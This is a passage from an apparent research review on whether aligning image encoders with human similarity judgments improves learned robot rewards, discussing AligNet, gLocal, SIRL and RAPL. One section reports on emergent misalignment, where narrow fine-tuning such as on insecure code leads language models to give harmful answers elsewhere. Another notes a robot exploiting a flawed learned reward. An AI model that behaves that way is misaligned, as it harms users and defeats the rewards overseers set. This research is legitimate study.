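| Accuracy tests averaged | Correlation of the average with capability | Partial correlation of agreement | 20 encoders | 80 encoders | 200 encoders |
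|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 26% | 82% | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 15% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 7% | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 6% | 9% | 15% |

Ten tests on photographs of objects would be less useful than they appear in the table, because they all miss the same problems. Tests of depth, position, counting and physical contact would be better for checking a robot's reward.

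A latent-variable model uses the same tests more efficiently. It treats them as noisy measures of one unseen capability, estimates from their correlations how closely each reflects it, and then tests whether agreement predicts generalization beyond that capability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this approach, but it needs a lot of data. They simulated a predictor that overlapped heavily with its control and had a true partial correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. Detecting that correlation with 80% probability took about 200 cases with a perfectly reliable control, 400 with a control of reliability 0.8, and 2,300 with one of reliability 0.4. Forty families of encoders may provide only as much information as about 80 independent encoders, so the results will often be inconclusive. Ordinary partial correlations also need more cases than many studies have. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension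 and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) calculates that 61 cases can reliably detect only partial correlations of at least 0.35, and 32 cases only those of at least 0.48.

These models also assume that the tests measure the capability that matters. Agreement among ten accuracy tests shows that they have something in common, but rewards might depend on something else. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (2015) reports a similar objection to correcting correlations between IQ and job performance for measurement error, which is that the correction assumes the validity it is supposed to establish.

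When a study has only one accuracy measure, it can still report how good that measure must be for its conclusion to hold. Let *R* be the share of the variation in measured accuracy that reflects the hidden capability. Correcting for the rest changes the numerator of the partial correlation to *r*_AG − *r*_AC *r*_CG/*R*, which is zero when

*R* = *r*_AC *r*_CG / *r*_AG.

In the example, the threshold for *R* is 0.64 × 0.56/0.56, or 0.64. Agreement adds something only if *R* is above the threshold, and here *R* is exactly 0.64. If agreement had correlated with generalization at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the threshold would have been 0.51, and the case for agreement would have been stronger.

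Westfall and Yarkoni give a real example of this kind of analysis. Honesty-humility, a proposed sixth personality trait, predicted drug use beyond the usual five only if the questionnaires had reliabilities of at least 0.78, and their estimated reliabilities averaged 0.74.

### Accurate image models that agree less with people

The false gain arises only if agreement and capability are correlated. If they aren't, there is no need to control for accuracy. In image models, the relationship between agreement and accuracy is much less simple than the example assumes.

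*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) compared 26 image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 with human data on the similarity and typicality of pictures, including ratings and response times. ImageNet accuracy rose from around 60% to around 80% over the later part of that period, but predictions of the human data did not improve. The best predictor overall was a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network with 66% accuracy. Its similarities correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of image pairs. The study scored every layer and kept each network's best, which gives deeper networks, mostly the newer and more accurate ones, more chances to do well. This choice therefore can't explain why they did no better. The comparison included no models trained on captions, which later did well on similarity judgments.

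*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found a decline in agreement with human similarity judgments among better classifiers. It used a dataset in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. A network's score is its average agreement with these choices. Untrained networks score 64.3, and disagreement among people limits the score to 73.9.

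Kumar and colleagues trained 722 classifiers, varying depth, width, training time and other settings. As accuracy rose, the agreement score improved and then fell, peaking at only 20% to 40% accuracy. Beyond the peak, accuracy and score correlated at −0.84 in their comparison of standard and shallow networks. A 200-layer network scored 67.6 after full training but 69.5 when they stopped its training early. It also scored about the same as a 3-layer network whose accuracy was 45 points lower.

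Günther and colleagues suspect that classification training puts too much weight on fine distinctions, because it penalizes confusing two species of salamander as much as confusing a salamander with a toaster. Kumar and colleagues have some evidence on this. When they trained a 6-layer and a 200-layer network on fewer categories, the shallow network's advantage shrank but did not disappear. They also tested whether the decline came from the choice of layer, the way of comparing images, insensitivity to distortion or reliance on fine detail, but none of these explained it.

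The patches test low-level perception, so the decline may not extend to judgments about objects or tidy kitchens. Other work also finds accuracy a poor guide to human-likeness. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) reports no apparent relation between models' similarity to human contrast perception and their performance on higher-level tasks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes earlier results in which scores for similarity to brain activity and behaviour rose with ImageNet accuracy but levelled off among the most accurate models.

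This means agreement clearly doesn't just duplicate accuracy, so it could add information, though this alone doesn't show that it does. Because a straight line can't describe a relation that rises and then falls, a linear adjustment does not hold accuracy constant. Researchers should fit a curve or compare encoders within narrow bands of accuracy. Where the relation is negative, an imperfect control can make agreement look harmful. If the hidden capability in the example correlated at −0.8 with agreement, the partial correlation would be −0.32, even though agreement still had no effect.

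### Effective robustness

Research on image classifiers has a ready-made way of asking what accuracy leaves unexplained. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the researchers tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on new image collections very well. For 78 standard models, it explained between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation, depending on the collection. They define a model's effective robustness as

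ρ = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift),

where β is the accuracy after the shift that standard models with the same starting accuracy achieve. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, researchers usually get β by converting each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), fitting a straight line and converting back.

The same calculation works for rewards. Suppose that heads on ordinary encoders follow the line logit(after) = 0.7 × logit(before). A head with 90% pairwise accuracy before the shift should have 82% after it, and a head with 80% should have 73%. If the first actually gets 84% and the second 78%, their effective robustness is about 2 and 5 points, respectively. The second head has higher effective robustness, but the developer should still choose the first because it is right more often after the shift.

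Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much modifying a model changes its accuracy on the shifted data. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they were less accurate on the shifted data than models trained without it.

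The amount that agreement could add to accuracy as a predictor depends on the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy before and after many shifts, across architectures, training set sizes and training times. If accuracy explains 95% of the variation after a move to a new kitchen, agreement can explain at most 5% more. They also found weaker correlations under some shifts, including some artificial image corruptions and a change in tissue slides. For rewards, the correlation should be weakest when the shift separates the goal from a misleading cue, as Clymer and colleagues' results suggest. Agreement could add the most there, so a study that only changes the inputs could miss its main benefit.

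Fitting the line for rewards also requires a familiar test hard enough to keep accuracy below about 99%, because above that level one or two mislabelled pairs can greatly change a head's accuracy on the logit scale. The ordinary encoders that define the line should come from several families, and researchers should choose them without looking at agreement.

Effective robustness doesn't solve the problem of an imperfect baseline, because it adjusts for the same measured accuracy. In the example with a hidden capability, agreement would have a correlation of about 0.24 with effective robustness despite having no effect on it. Training data could also link agreement to effective robustness. More varied training data was the only change that Taori and colleagues found to improve robustness across several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image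 Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that enlarging a training set without changing its composition does not affect effective robustness. Large, varied training sets also seem to raise agreement with people, so agreement and effective robustness could rise together for that reason alone.

Recent studies have related human-likeness to robustness but did not fit rewards. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, including measures of similarity to brains and human behaviour. Average alignment was only weakly related to resistance to adversarial attacks, but some individual benchmarks, especially those concerning texture and shape, predicted it strongly. These correlations need confirming on new models, because even if all 106 benchmarks were independent and unrelated to robustness, the best of them would typically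 show a correlation of about 0.25 by chance across 118 models.

*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the incremental claim by using effective robustness as the outcome for 70 ImageNet models. Models whose representations resembled activity in early visual areas were consistently more robust to changes in texture. For higher visual areas, which respond more to whole objects, resemblance was related to robustness only when the researchers measured brain activity with synthetic images. They found no such relation with natural photographs, which most human similarity judgments also use.

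## Fine-tuning encoders on human similarity judgments

Comparing ready-made encoders can't show whether agreement with people has an effect of its own, because the encoders may also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data. An experimenter can keep these the same by training one encoder to agree better with people and comparing it with the original. But the extra training also changes other things about the encoder, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of agreement alone.

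### What else changes, and which control arms separate it

Fine-tuning gives the encoder new images, extra training steps and a new loss. In some methods the encoder also learns from a second network, the teacher, which may contain information that the encoder lacks. Any of these could improve a learned reward even if the human judgments had no effect.

A control arm is an encoder that gets the same treatment except for the factor being tested. Training with the original objective, on the same pictures and for the same number of steps, controls for the pictures and the steps. Shuffling the human answers, as suggested earlier, also controls for the new loss, but it isn't neutral. With random answers to an odd-one-out question, each of the three pairs is the closest a third of the time, so the average loss is lowest (log 3, or 1.10) when the encoder gives each pair a probability of one third.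 An encoder that gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.61. Unless the encoder memorizes the answers, training therefore pushes it to treat all pairs as equally similar. This could damage the encoder, and human answers might beat shuffled ones only because of that damage.

Answers from another model avoid this problem because they are consistent enough to learn from but contain no new human judgments. An experimenter can also lower the encoder's agreement with people by training it on answers that people rejected. If the learned rewards then get worse, that is only weak evidence that agreement helps, since most arbitrary changes to a good encoder would make them worse.

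The following numbers are invented.

| Version of the encoder | Agreement | Reward accuracy after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 70% |
| Extra training, original objective | 45% | 72% |
| Shuffled human answers | 38% | 66% |
| Another model's answers | 50% | 75% |
| Human answers | 60% | 77% |
| Answers that people rejected | 30% | 60% |

Fine-tuning on human answers appears to add 11 points compared with shuffled answers, 7 compared with the original encoder, and only 2 compared with another model's answers. Even the last comparison is imperfect, because fine-tuning on the other model's answers also raised agreement by 5 points, so the 2-point gain reflects only the further increase from 50% to 60%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 7,000 test comparisons per encoder, or fewer if both encoders are tested on the same ones. The experimenter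 would also have to repeat the fine-tuning several times, since two runs with the same data can differ by 2 points by chance.

The experimenter should measure agreement in every arm, using pictures and people not used in training. If agreement didn't rise, the experiment hasn't tested the effect of agreement. If agreement does improve the reward, larger increases in agreement should also bring larger improvements. Moving an encoder toward people's similarities in steps, as Wynn and colleagues did with their tables, is a weak version of this check because every other change to the encoder also grows with each step. A better check would keep the amount of training fixed and vary the share of answers that come from people rather than another model.

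### Matched controls in a study of language models

Research on emergent misalignment shows why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so a model may behave worse after fine-tuning whatever the data contained.

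Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. They tested for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour with 3,202 items, leaving out items from the same domain as the training data.

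Domingues and colleagues tested the controls on the same items and report that their susceptibility was near zero. Neither fine-tuning in general nor the harmful subject matter of many test items can therefore explain most of the harmful behaviour, so the likely cause is the bad answers in the training data. However, they trained each model only once per dataset. Using the same seed for a model and its control makes the two more comparable but doesn't show how much the difference between them would vary with another seed.

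An encoder study can copy this design by keeping the pictures, settings and seed the same and replacing only the similarity judgments.

### Equal agreement with opposite effects

The simplest intervention is the linear probing described earlier, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and multiplies its vectors by a fitted matrix *W*. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a matrix fitted to THINGS answers also raised agreement with human judgments on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to one set of pictures or one kind of question.

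*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the transformed vectors are also more useful by comparing two ways of fitting *W* to a larger set of 4.7 million THINGS answers. The "naive" method minimizes the error in predicting the answers plus a penalty λ‖*W*‖². This penalty pulls every entry of *W* toward zero, so *W* tends to erase information that is of little help in predicting the answers, such as the difference between two breeds of dog.

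Their alternative, gLocal, minimizes

(1 − α)*L*(answers) + α*L*(neighbours) + λ‖*W* − *cI*‖²,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *c* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*. The penalty now pulls *W* toward a matrix that rescales all the vectors equally, which leaves their relative similarities as they were. The neighbour loss compares the similarities among ImageNet pictures before and after the transformation, and α sets how much it counts. The researchers chose α and λ by how well *W* fitted human answers, so they did not tune the method to the tasks in the table below.

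The table shows their results for one large CLIP model. Five-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier fitted to the vectors of five labelled pictures per class. Anomaly detection measures how often an unusual picture gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one; guessing would give 50%. Both are averages over several datasets.

| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | Five-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
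|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Naive transformation | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| gLocal transformation | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The two transformed encoders agree with people equally well, but their five-shot accuracies differ by 22 points. They also scored almost the same on three other sets of human similarity judgments, so a developer could not have told from these agreement scores that one of the transformations was harmful. Checking local structure would have revealed the problem, because only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept their nearest neighbour after the naive transformation, compared with 76.3% after gLocal.

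This is strong evidence that raising agreement is not enough to improve learning from few examples. Agreement may still matter, since gLocal raised it and also improved accuracy. The improvement was largest on tasks that depend on broad categories. On Entity-13, which trains a classifier on some members of a broad category and tests it on others, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100, it rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on Entity-13 and a similar dataset, but hardly at all elsewhere.

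Exposure to ImageNet pictures can't explain these gains. Without the human answers, both the neighbour loss and the penalty are lowest when *W* changes nothing, so the rest of the procedure would have returned the original encoder. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to lower agreement by replacing each human choice with an object the person had not chosen. Fitting gLocal to these answers either left the encoder unchanged or made its performance substantially worse, so the content of the answers matters.

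They did not report an arm with consistent answers from a source other than people, such as WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Fitting *W* to answers computed from WordNet might work just as well, because THINGS answers mostly reflect broad categories such as animals and tools, and Entity-13 tests broad categories taken from WordNet. The gain would then come from category information, which human judgments happen to contain.

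### Judgments of layout, pose and number

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of judgment, from NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. For each triplet, people chose which of two variations was more similar to a reference picture. The dataset includes only triplets with six to ten unanimous ratings. The three pictures show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects.

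If *d*(near) is the encoder's distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and *d*(far) is its distance to the other one, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − [*d*(far) − *d*(near)]).

With distances of 0.32 and 0.30, the order is right but the loss is still 0.03. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.05, so the training doesn't push the two variations apart indefinitely. Sundaram and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small add-on matrices instead of changing all the weights.

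Sundaram and colleagues tested the encoders on tasks that depend on what is in a picture and where. For segmentation, which labels each region of a picture, they froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on its patch vectors. The aligned versions of two encoders, DINO and DINOv2, beat the originals in 16 of 20 comparisons. All four losses came from DINOv2 on collections in its pretraining data, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have moved the encoder away from familiar data. Aligned encoders also won 27 of 36 comparisons on estimating depth and 35 of 36 on counting objects. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because many comparisons are different measures of the same encoder on the same pictures.

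Accuracy at classifying natural images fell, plausibly because the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show roughly the same content, so the loss does little to preserve distinctions between categories. The training data may also explain the improvement in counting. Sundaram and colleagues point out that many NIGHTS triplets contain different numbers of objects, so training on people's answers may have taught the encoder about number directly.

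The main control was the original encoder. To check whether the benefit came from training on computer-generated pictures, Sundaram and colleagues also included SynCLR, an encoder pretrained on such pictures, and attributed further changes in its performance to human alignment. That conclusion is too strong, because SynCLR had not been trained on these pictures or with this loss, and learning to tell close variations apart could be useful regardless of which one people choose. Training on the same triplets with another encoder's choices in place of the human ones would test whether the human judgments matter.

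They also fine-tuned on other sets of human judgments and found that NIGHTS improved generalization the most, ahead of judgments about small distortions or broad categories. The datasets also used different images, so the comparison can't show whether the images or the judgments caused the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to treat agreement with human judgments as a single quantity that is good or bad for an encoder, so a developer has to ask which judgments the encoder should match and for what task.

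*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found that the level of the judgments matters. How well people could interpret an encoder's features was strongly correlated with the encoder's agreement with human judgments of broad similarities, but not of fine ones. The correlations for fine similarities ranged from −0.47 to 0.26, and their *p*-values are consistent with a sample of six models. If so, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so these results are only weak evidence that agreement on fine similarities is unrelated to interpretability.

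### AligNet and its unaligned teacher

The largest intervention is AligNet, introduced in the 2024 preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature*.

AligNet starts with a teacher, a large encoder called SigLIP that learned from captioned images. A linear transformation fitted to THINGS answers raises the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. AligNet then clusters ImageNet pictures by their transformed vectors and draws 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gives the probability of each picture being the odd one out. Other encoders, the students, learn to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from their starting values.

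A student could benefit from this procedure simply because SigLIP is a better encoder. A control called UnaligNet therefore used the same procedure with the original teacher, without the transformation fitted to human answers. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for four of the students.

| Student | Original | After UnaligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
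| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, a smaller version | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

The human answers clearly raised agreement, but for the two students trained on ImageNet labels, about half of the increase occurred even with the unaligned teacher.

To check that the two treatments differed in human-likeness, the researchers picked 200 pairs of pictures on which the AligNet and UnaligNet versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They asked 49 people how similar the pictures were in meaning. These ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and −0.12 with the UnaligNet version's. The instructions told people to ignore superficial features such as style, so the result is specifically about similarity of meaning.

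With a single labelled picture per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy at recognizing pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7. The advantage over UnaligNet was much smaller, but consistent and statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the teacher and the training method. Comparing AligNet only with the original encoders would therefore have overstated the effect of human judgments.

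UnaligNet also raised most students' agreement with human judgments, so greater agreement could still explain some of its benefit. DINOv2 would be the most informative student because the unaligned teacher slightly lowered its agreement. If DINOv2's one-shot accuracy still rose, greater agreement can't have been the reason.

In other controls, one-shot accuracy was substantially lower when the researchers drew triplets at random, but about the same when they used ImageNet's labels instead of clusters. Students trained directly on the human answers in THINGS nearly always had lower one-shot accuracy on ImageNet than the original encoders. As with the naive transformation, training on human judgments hurt performance when it did too little to preserve the encoder's existing representations.

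**Distribution shift.** In each of the four BREEDS benchmarks, which include Entity-13, a classifier is trained on some subclasses and tested on others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and be tested on poodles. AligNet improved every student's results on all four benchmarks. This is the result closest to the claim about rewards, but the researchers report no comparison with UnaligNet on these benchmarks.

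That comparison is badly needed because BREEDS and AligNet's triplets both use ImageNet pictures. The encoder could have learned from the teacher to place poodles near Dalmatians before the classifier was trained on Dalmatians, so the shift may have been new only to the classifier. One result supports this concern: a network trained only on AligNet's triplets, from random starting weights, matched the pretrained students on two of the four benchmarks. Yet it reached only about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Doing well on those two benchmarks apparently requires little beyond what a network can learn from AligNet's triplets.

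However, the teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on AligNet, and that gain can't have come from a more capable teacher. The researchers take this as a sign that the human judgments matter, but it could also reflect the extra training on ImageNet pictures, which only a control arm could rule out.

AligNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. Overlap between training and test pictures is less of a concern on this set. However, across six ImageNet test sets, students already trained on ImageNet improved least, which would be expected if some of the benefit came from seeing ImageNet pictures. The average gains were only 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on paintings, sculptures and the like, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger encoder,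 the effect on these test sets was negligible or harmful, so results from older encoders may overstate what a developer would gain today.

Comparing three student models that differ only in size gives a rough check of whether larger increases in agreement with human judgments bring larger benefits.

| Student | Rise in agreement | Part not obtained with UnaligNet | Rise in ten-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
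| ViT-S | 20.2 points | 9.5 points | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B | 25.5 points | 13.0 points | 6.3 points |
| ViT-L | 25.9 points | 11.5 points | 8.3 points |

Students with a larger total rise in agreement also had a larger rise in accuracy, but this pattern doesn't hold for the part of the rise in agreement that required human answers. Three students from one family are too few to settle the matter, and the larger ones may be better at learning from any new training. A better test would vary the share of human answers while keeping the student the same.

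### Changing when the judgments come in, and whose they are

*Beginning with You* (2025) starts by training a CLIP image encoder on the human judgments in NIGHTS, making 32 passes through the data before any training on captioned images. This order suits an experiment because the encoder and its control can then go through identical training on captions, so any lasting difference would have to come from the first stage. That stage still needs its own control, since 32 passes through 20,000 triplets are extra training that could help regardless of the human judgments.

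*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) varies whose similarity judgments guide the fine-tuning of models that predict a person's brain activity from a picture. The researchers collected similarity judgments on 100 pictures from each of eight people and used them to adapt a general model of similarity to each person. They then fine-tuned each brain model toward either the general similarities or the personal ones, using a frozen copy to limit how far its predictions could move. Both arms use the same loss and procedure, so the comparison isolates the value of matching a particular person. For a household robot, the same design could test whether an encoder fitted to its owner's judgments gives a better reward than one fitted to the average person's.

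### From vision tasks to rewards

These studies tested encoders on classification, anomaly detection, segmentation, depth estimation and counting. None fitted a reward to human preferences, so applying their results to learned rewards requires several assumptions.

One fairly safe assumption is that a reward head learns from an encoder in much the same way as the classifiers did. Both are small functions fitted on frozen vectors, often from little data. The reward model in *Rewarding DINO* also takes patch vectors as input, as Sundaram and colleagues' segmentation layer does.

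An encoder that helps a classifier recognize new members of a category may not help a reward head choose the right goal. Class labels specify which pictures are dogs, and BREEDS tests whether the classifier extends the label to new breeds. Preferences may not specify the goal, as in the red mug example, and AligNet's grouping by kind would then help only if the person cared about kind. Demircan and colleagues also found that two of the three alignment methods they tested made networks worse at learning simple rewards.

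Fine-tuning on the judgments must also preserve the differences that the reward depends on. AligNet moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together relative to other pictures, but a reward for carrying coffee has to separate an upright mug from a tipped one. If fine-tuning halves the distance between those two pictures, the head needs weights twice as large to give them the same difference in reward, and with little feedback it will tend to rely on other features. AligNet improved most students' agreement with people on fine distinctions within a category, from 46.0% to 60.0% for ViT-B, which suggests that it doesn't erase them all. But those questions compared different pictures from one category, such as three dogs, not two states of the same object. NIGHTS judgments cover pose and layout, so they may suit this reward better, though with some loss in recognizing what the object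 is.

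## Changing the representation on which a reward is learned

Robotics researchers have run the experiment that the vision studies left out. They used human answers to change a representation, built a reward on it, and measured how well the reward ranked behaviour or how well a robot trained on the reward behaved. Rewards built on the changed representations mostly did better than the rewards they were compared with, sometimes by wide margins. But the comparison rewards usually had less information about the task, which could explain the difference even if human-like features contributed nothing.

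### Asking which robot motions are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, trained an encoder on answers to the question of which two of three robot motions are most similar. If the person picks motions 1 and 2, and *d* is the squared distance between two motions' vectors, the loss is

max(0, *d*₁₂ − *d*₁₃ + α) + max(0, *d*₁₂ − *d*₂₃ + α),

where α is a margin. Training pulls the chosen pair together until the third motion is clearly further from both. The researchers then froze the encoder and fitted a separate reward head on it for each set of preferences.

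The first experiments used a simulated person in two settings, a small grid world and a seven-jointed robot arm at a table. Each motion of the arm was a list of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person attended to only four features: height above the table, tilt of the hand, distance from a laptop and distance from a human. These features determined which motions the person called similar, and every reward was a weighted sum of them.

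One baseline encoder learned to reconstruct motions without human input, and another had random weights. Others learned from preferences between motions. These preferences came either from one simulated person who weighed all four features equally or from 10 or 50 people with different rewards. Every encoder that used human answers got the same number, between 100 and 1,000. Bobu and colleagues then fitted 20 new rewards on each encoder, using 10 to 190 preferences per reward, and tested them on held-out preferences.

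With 1,000 answers, the similarity-trained encoder gave the most accurate rewards in both worlds. With only 100 answers about the arm, its rewards were no better than guessing unless it had first learned to reconstruct motions. The random network often beat the encoders trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an encoder trained on preferences can learn features that merely correlate with what matters.

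Giving the rival methods equal numbers of answers is a good control, but it doesn't quite equalize the information they receive. Choosing one of three pairs can convey log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while a preference conveys at most 1 bit. A preference also depends only on total reward. If one motion stays higher above the table and another stays further from the laptop, someone who values both equally may have no preference but can still see that the motions differ.

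The simulation assumes that people judge similarity by exactly the features their rewards use. A user study partly tested this assumption. Ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each person then gave 100 preferences for an assigned scenario, such as a smoky kitchen in which the arm should stay high above the table. The researchers fitted a reward to 70 of each person's preferences and tested it on the other 30.

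Rewards learned on the similarity-trained encoder were more accurate than rewards learned on a random network (*p* = 0.025). By the reported test statistic, the choice of encoder accounted for about 25% of the variation in accuracy. When the researchers trained the encoder on data from nine people and tested it on the tenth, the figure was 21% (*p* = 0.043), so the features carried over to a new person. Both effects were much smaller than in simulation.

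The user study compared the method with only one baseline, a random network whose representation used no human data. Bobu and colleagues chose it because it had been the best realistic baseline in simulation. However, each participant also answered 100 similarity questions, and the baseline made no use of those answers. A fairer baseline would have learned from 170 preferences per person instead of 70. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, height and distance from the laptop, before asking about similarity. The encoder therefore learned some of that description through the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they almost engineered the participants' representation. The test motions came from the same distribution as the training motions, so the study tests transfer to new rewards and new people but not to new situations.

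### Preference rankings that reshape an image encoder

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) moved from lists of joint positions to camera images. In its method, RAPL, a simulated person ranks three videos by the true reward. Training then places the best video closer to the second-best than to the worst. Training changes only the last layer of an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, which outputs 32 numbers per frame.

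RAPL has no reward head. It compares the robot's video with the closest of ten expert demonstrations, and the reward for frame *t* is

*r*(*t*) = −Σ *c*(*t*, *t*′) μ(*t*, *t*′),

where *c* is the distance between the robot's frame *t* and the expert's frame *t*′, and μ is the weight with which the method matches those two frames. The method chooses the weights that make the total distance as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. A robot therefore earns more reward when its video looks more like an expert's to the encoder.

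In a two-dimensional toy world, the robot had to push an object to a goal while avoiding a forbidden zone, or push two objects together instead of one at a time. In a more realistic simulator, a Franka robot arm had to do the grouping task. A harder "clutter" version added cubes that the arm should leave alone, and objects in several colours that were irrelevant to the task.

RAPL learned from 150 rankings. In the toy world, robots trained on its reward succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding and 60% at grouping, similar to robots trained on the true reward. A network that predicted reward directly from images, trained on the same rankings, performed similarly there. With the Franka arm, RAPL reached about 70% on grouping and 65% on clutter, while no other method got much above 10%.

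The table shows how well each reward's ranking of moments within a video matched the true reward's, averaged over 100 videos. In the last column, the researchers used a reward learned from videos of the Franka arm to score a different arm, the Kuka.

| Reward | Rankings | Expert demonstrations | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
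| Direct prediction | 150 | none | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Matching, video encoder (MVP) fine-tuned on task images | none | 10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Matching, same encoder without fine-tuning | none | 10 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Matching, ImageNet encoder | none | 10 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Matching, second video encoder (R3M) | none | 10 | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Direct prediction failed because its reward was wrong. After 350 rounds of training, the robot had learned to earn high predicted reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. Maps of which image regions mattered most showed that direct prediction relied on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal.

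Tian and colleagues attribute RAPL's success to its aligned representation, but no other method in the table differs from RAPL only in its representation. The four other matching rewards used the demonstrations but not the rankings, so their only feedback about grouping came from the demonstrations. Direct prediction used the rankings but not the demonstrations, and its reward took a different form. The study lacks an arm that uses the features direct prediction learned from the 150 rankings in the matching reward, with the same ten demonstrations. If that arm did as well as RAPL, the demonstrations and the matching would explain RAPL's advantage.

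Even a win over that arm wouldn't show that human-like features help, because the rankings reflect reward rather than similarity. Suppose three videos have rewards of 10, 6 and 1. An encoder that represents each video only by its reward places the second video 4 away from the best and the third 9 away. It satisfies every ranking of this kind while discarding everything else people notice. A run that enters the forbidden zone and a run that never reaches the goal could get the same number, although people would not call them alike. This is criterion contamination again, because the training meant to align the representation uses the reward itself.

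On the Kuka arm, robots trained on RAPL's transferred reward succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward, while success with the competing rewards stayed near zero. But the correlation with the true reward fell by about a fifth for both RAPL and direct prediction, so RAPL's advantage on the new arm may be mostly the advantage it already had on the old one. In the toy world, grouping success rose from about 60% to 80% when the researchers reused the reward for a longer robot, but a longer robot can push two objects together more easily. None of the tests first made a cue such as colour a reliable guide to the goal and then put the two in conflict, as the choice between a blue mug and a red bowl does.

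### Twenty rankings on a real robot

*What Matters to You?* used a simulated person in every experiment. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected rankings from a real user, who wanted a Franka arm to lift a cup by its handle, hold a fork by its handle and set it gently in a bowl, and pick up a bag of chips by its edges. The arm's policy had learned each task from 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad behavior.

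The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings, and the researchers used the reward to generate 200 more rankings automatically. They then adjusted the policy on the generated rankings by direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on rankings without a simulator. The user judged the results in 15 arrangements of each task, and the table gives the share judged good.

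| Source of the rankings used for training | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
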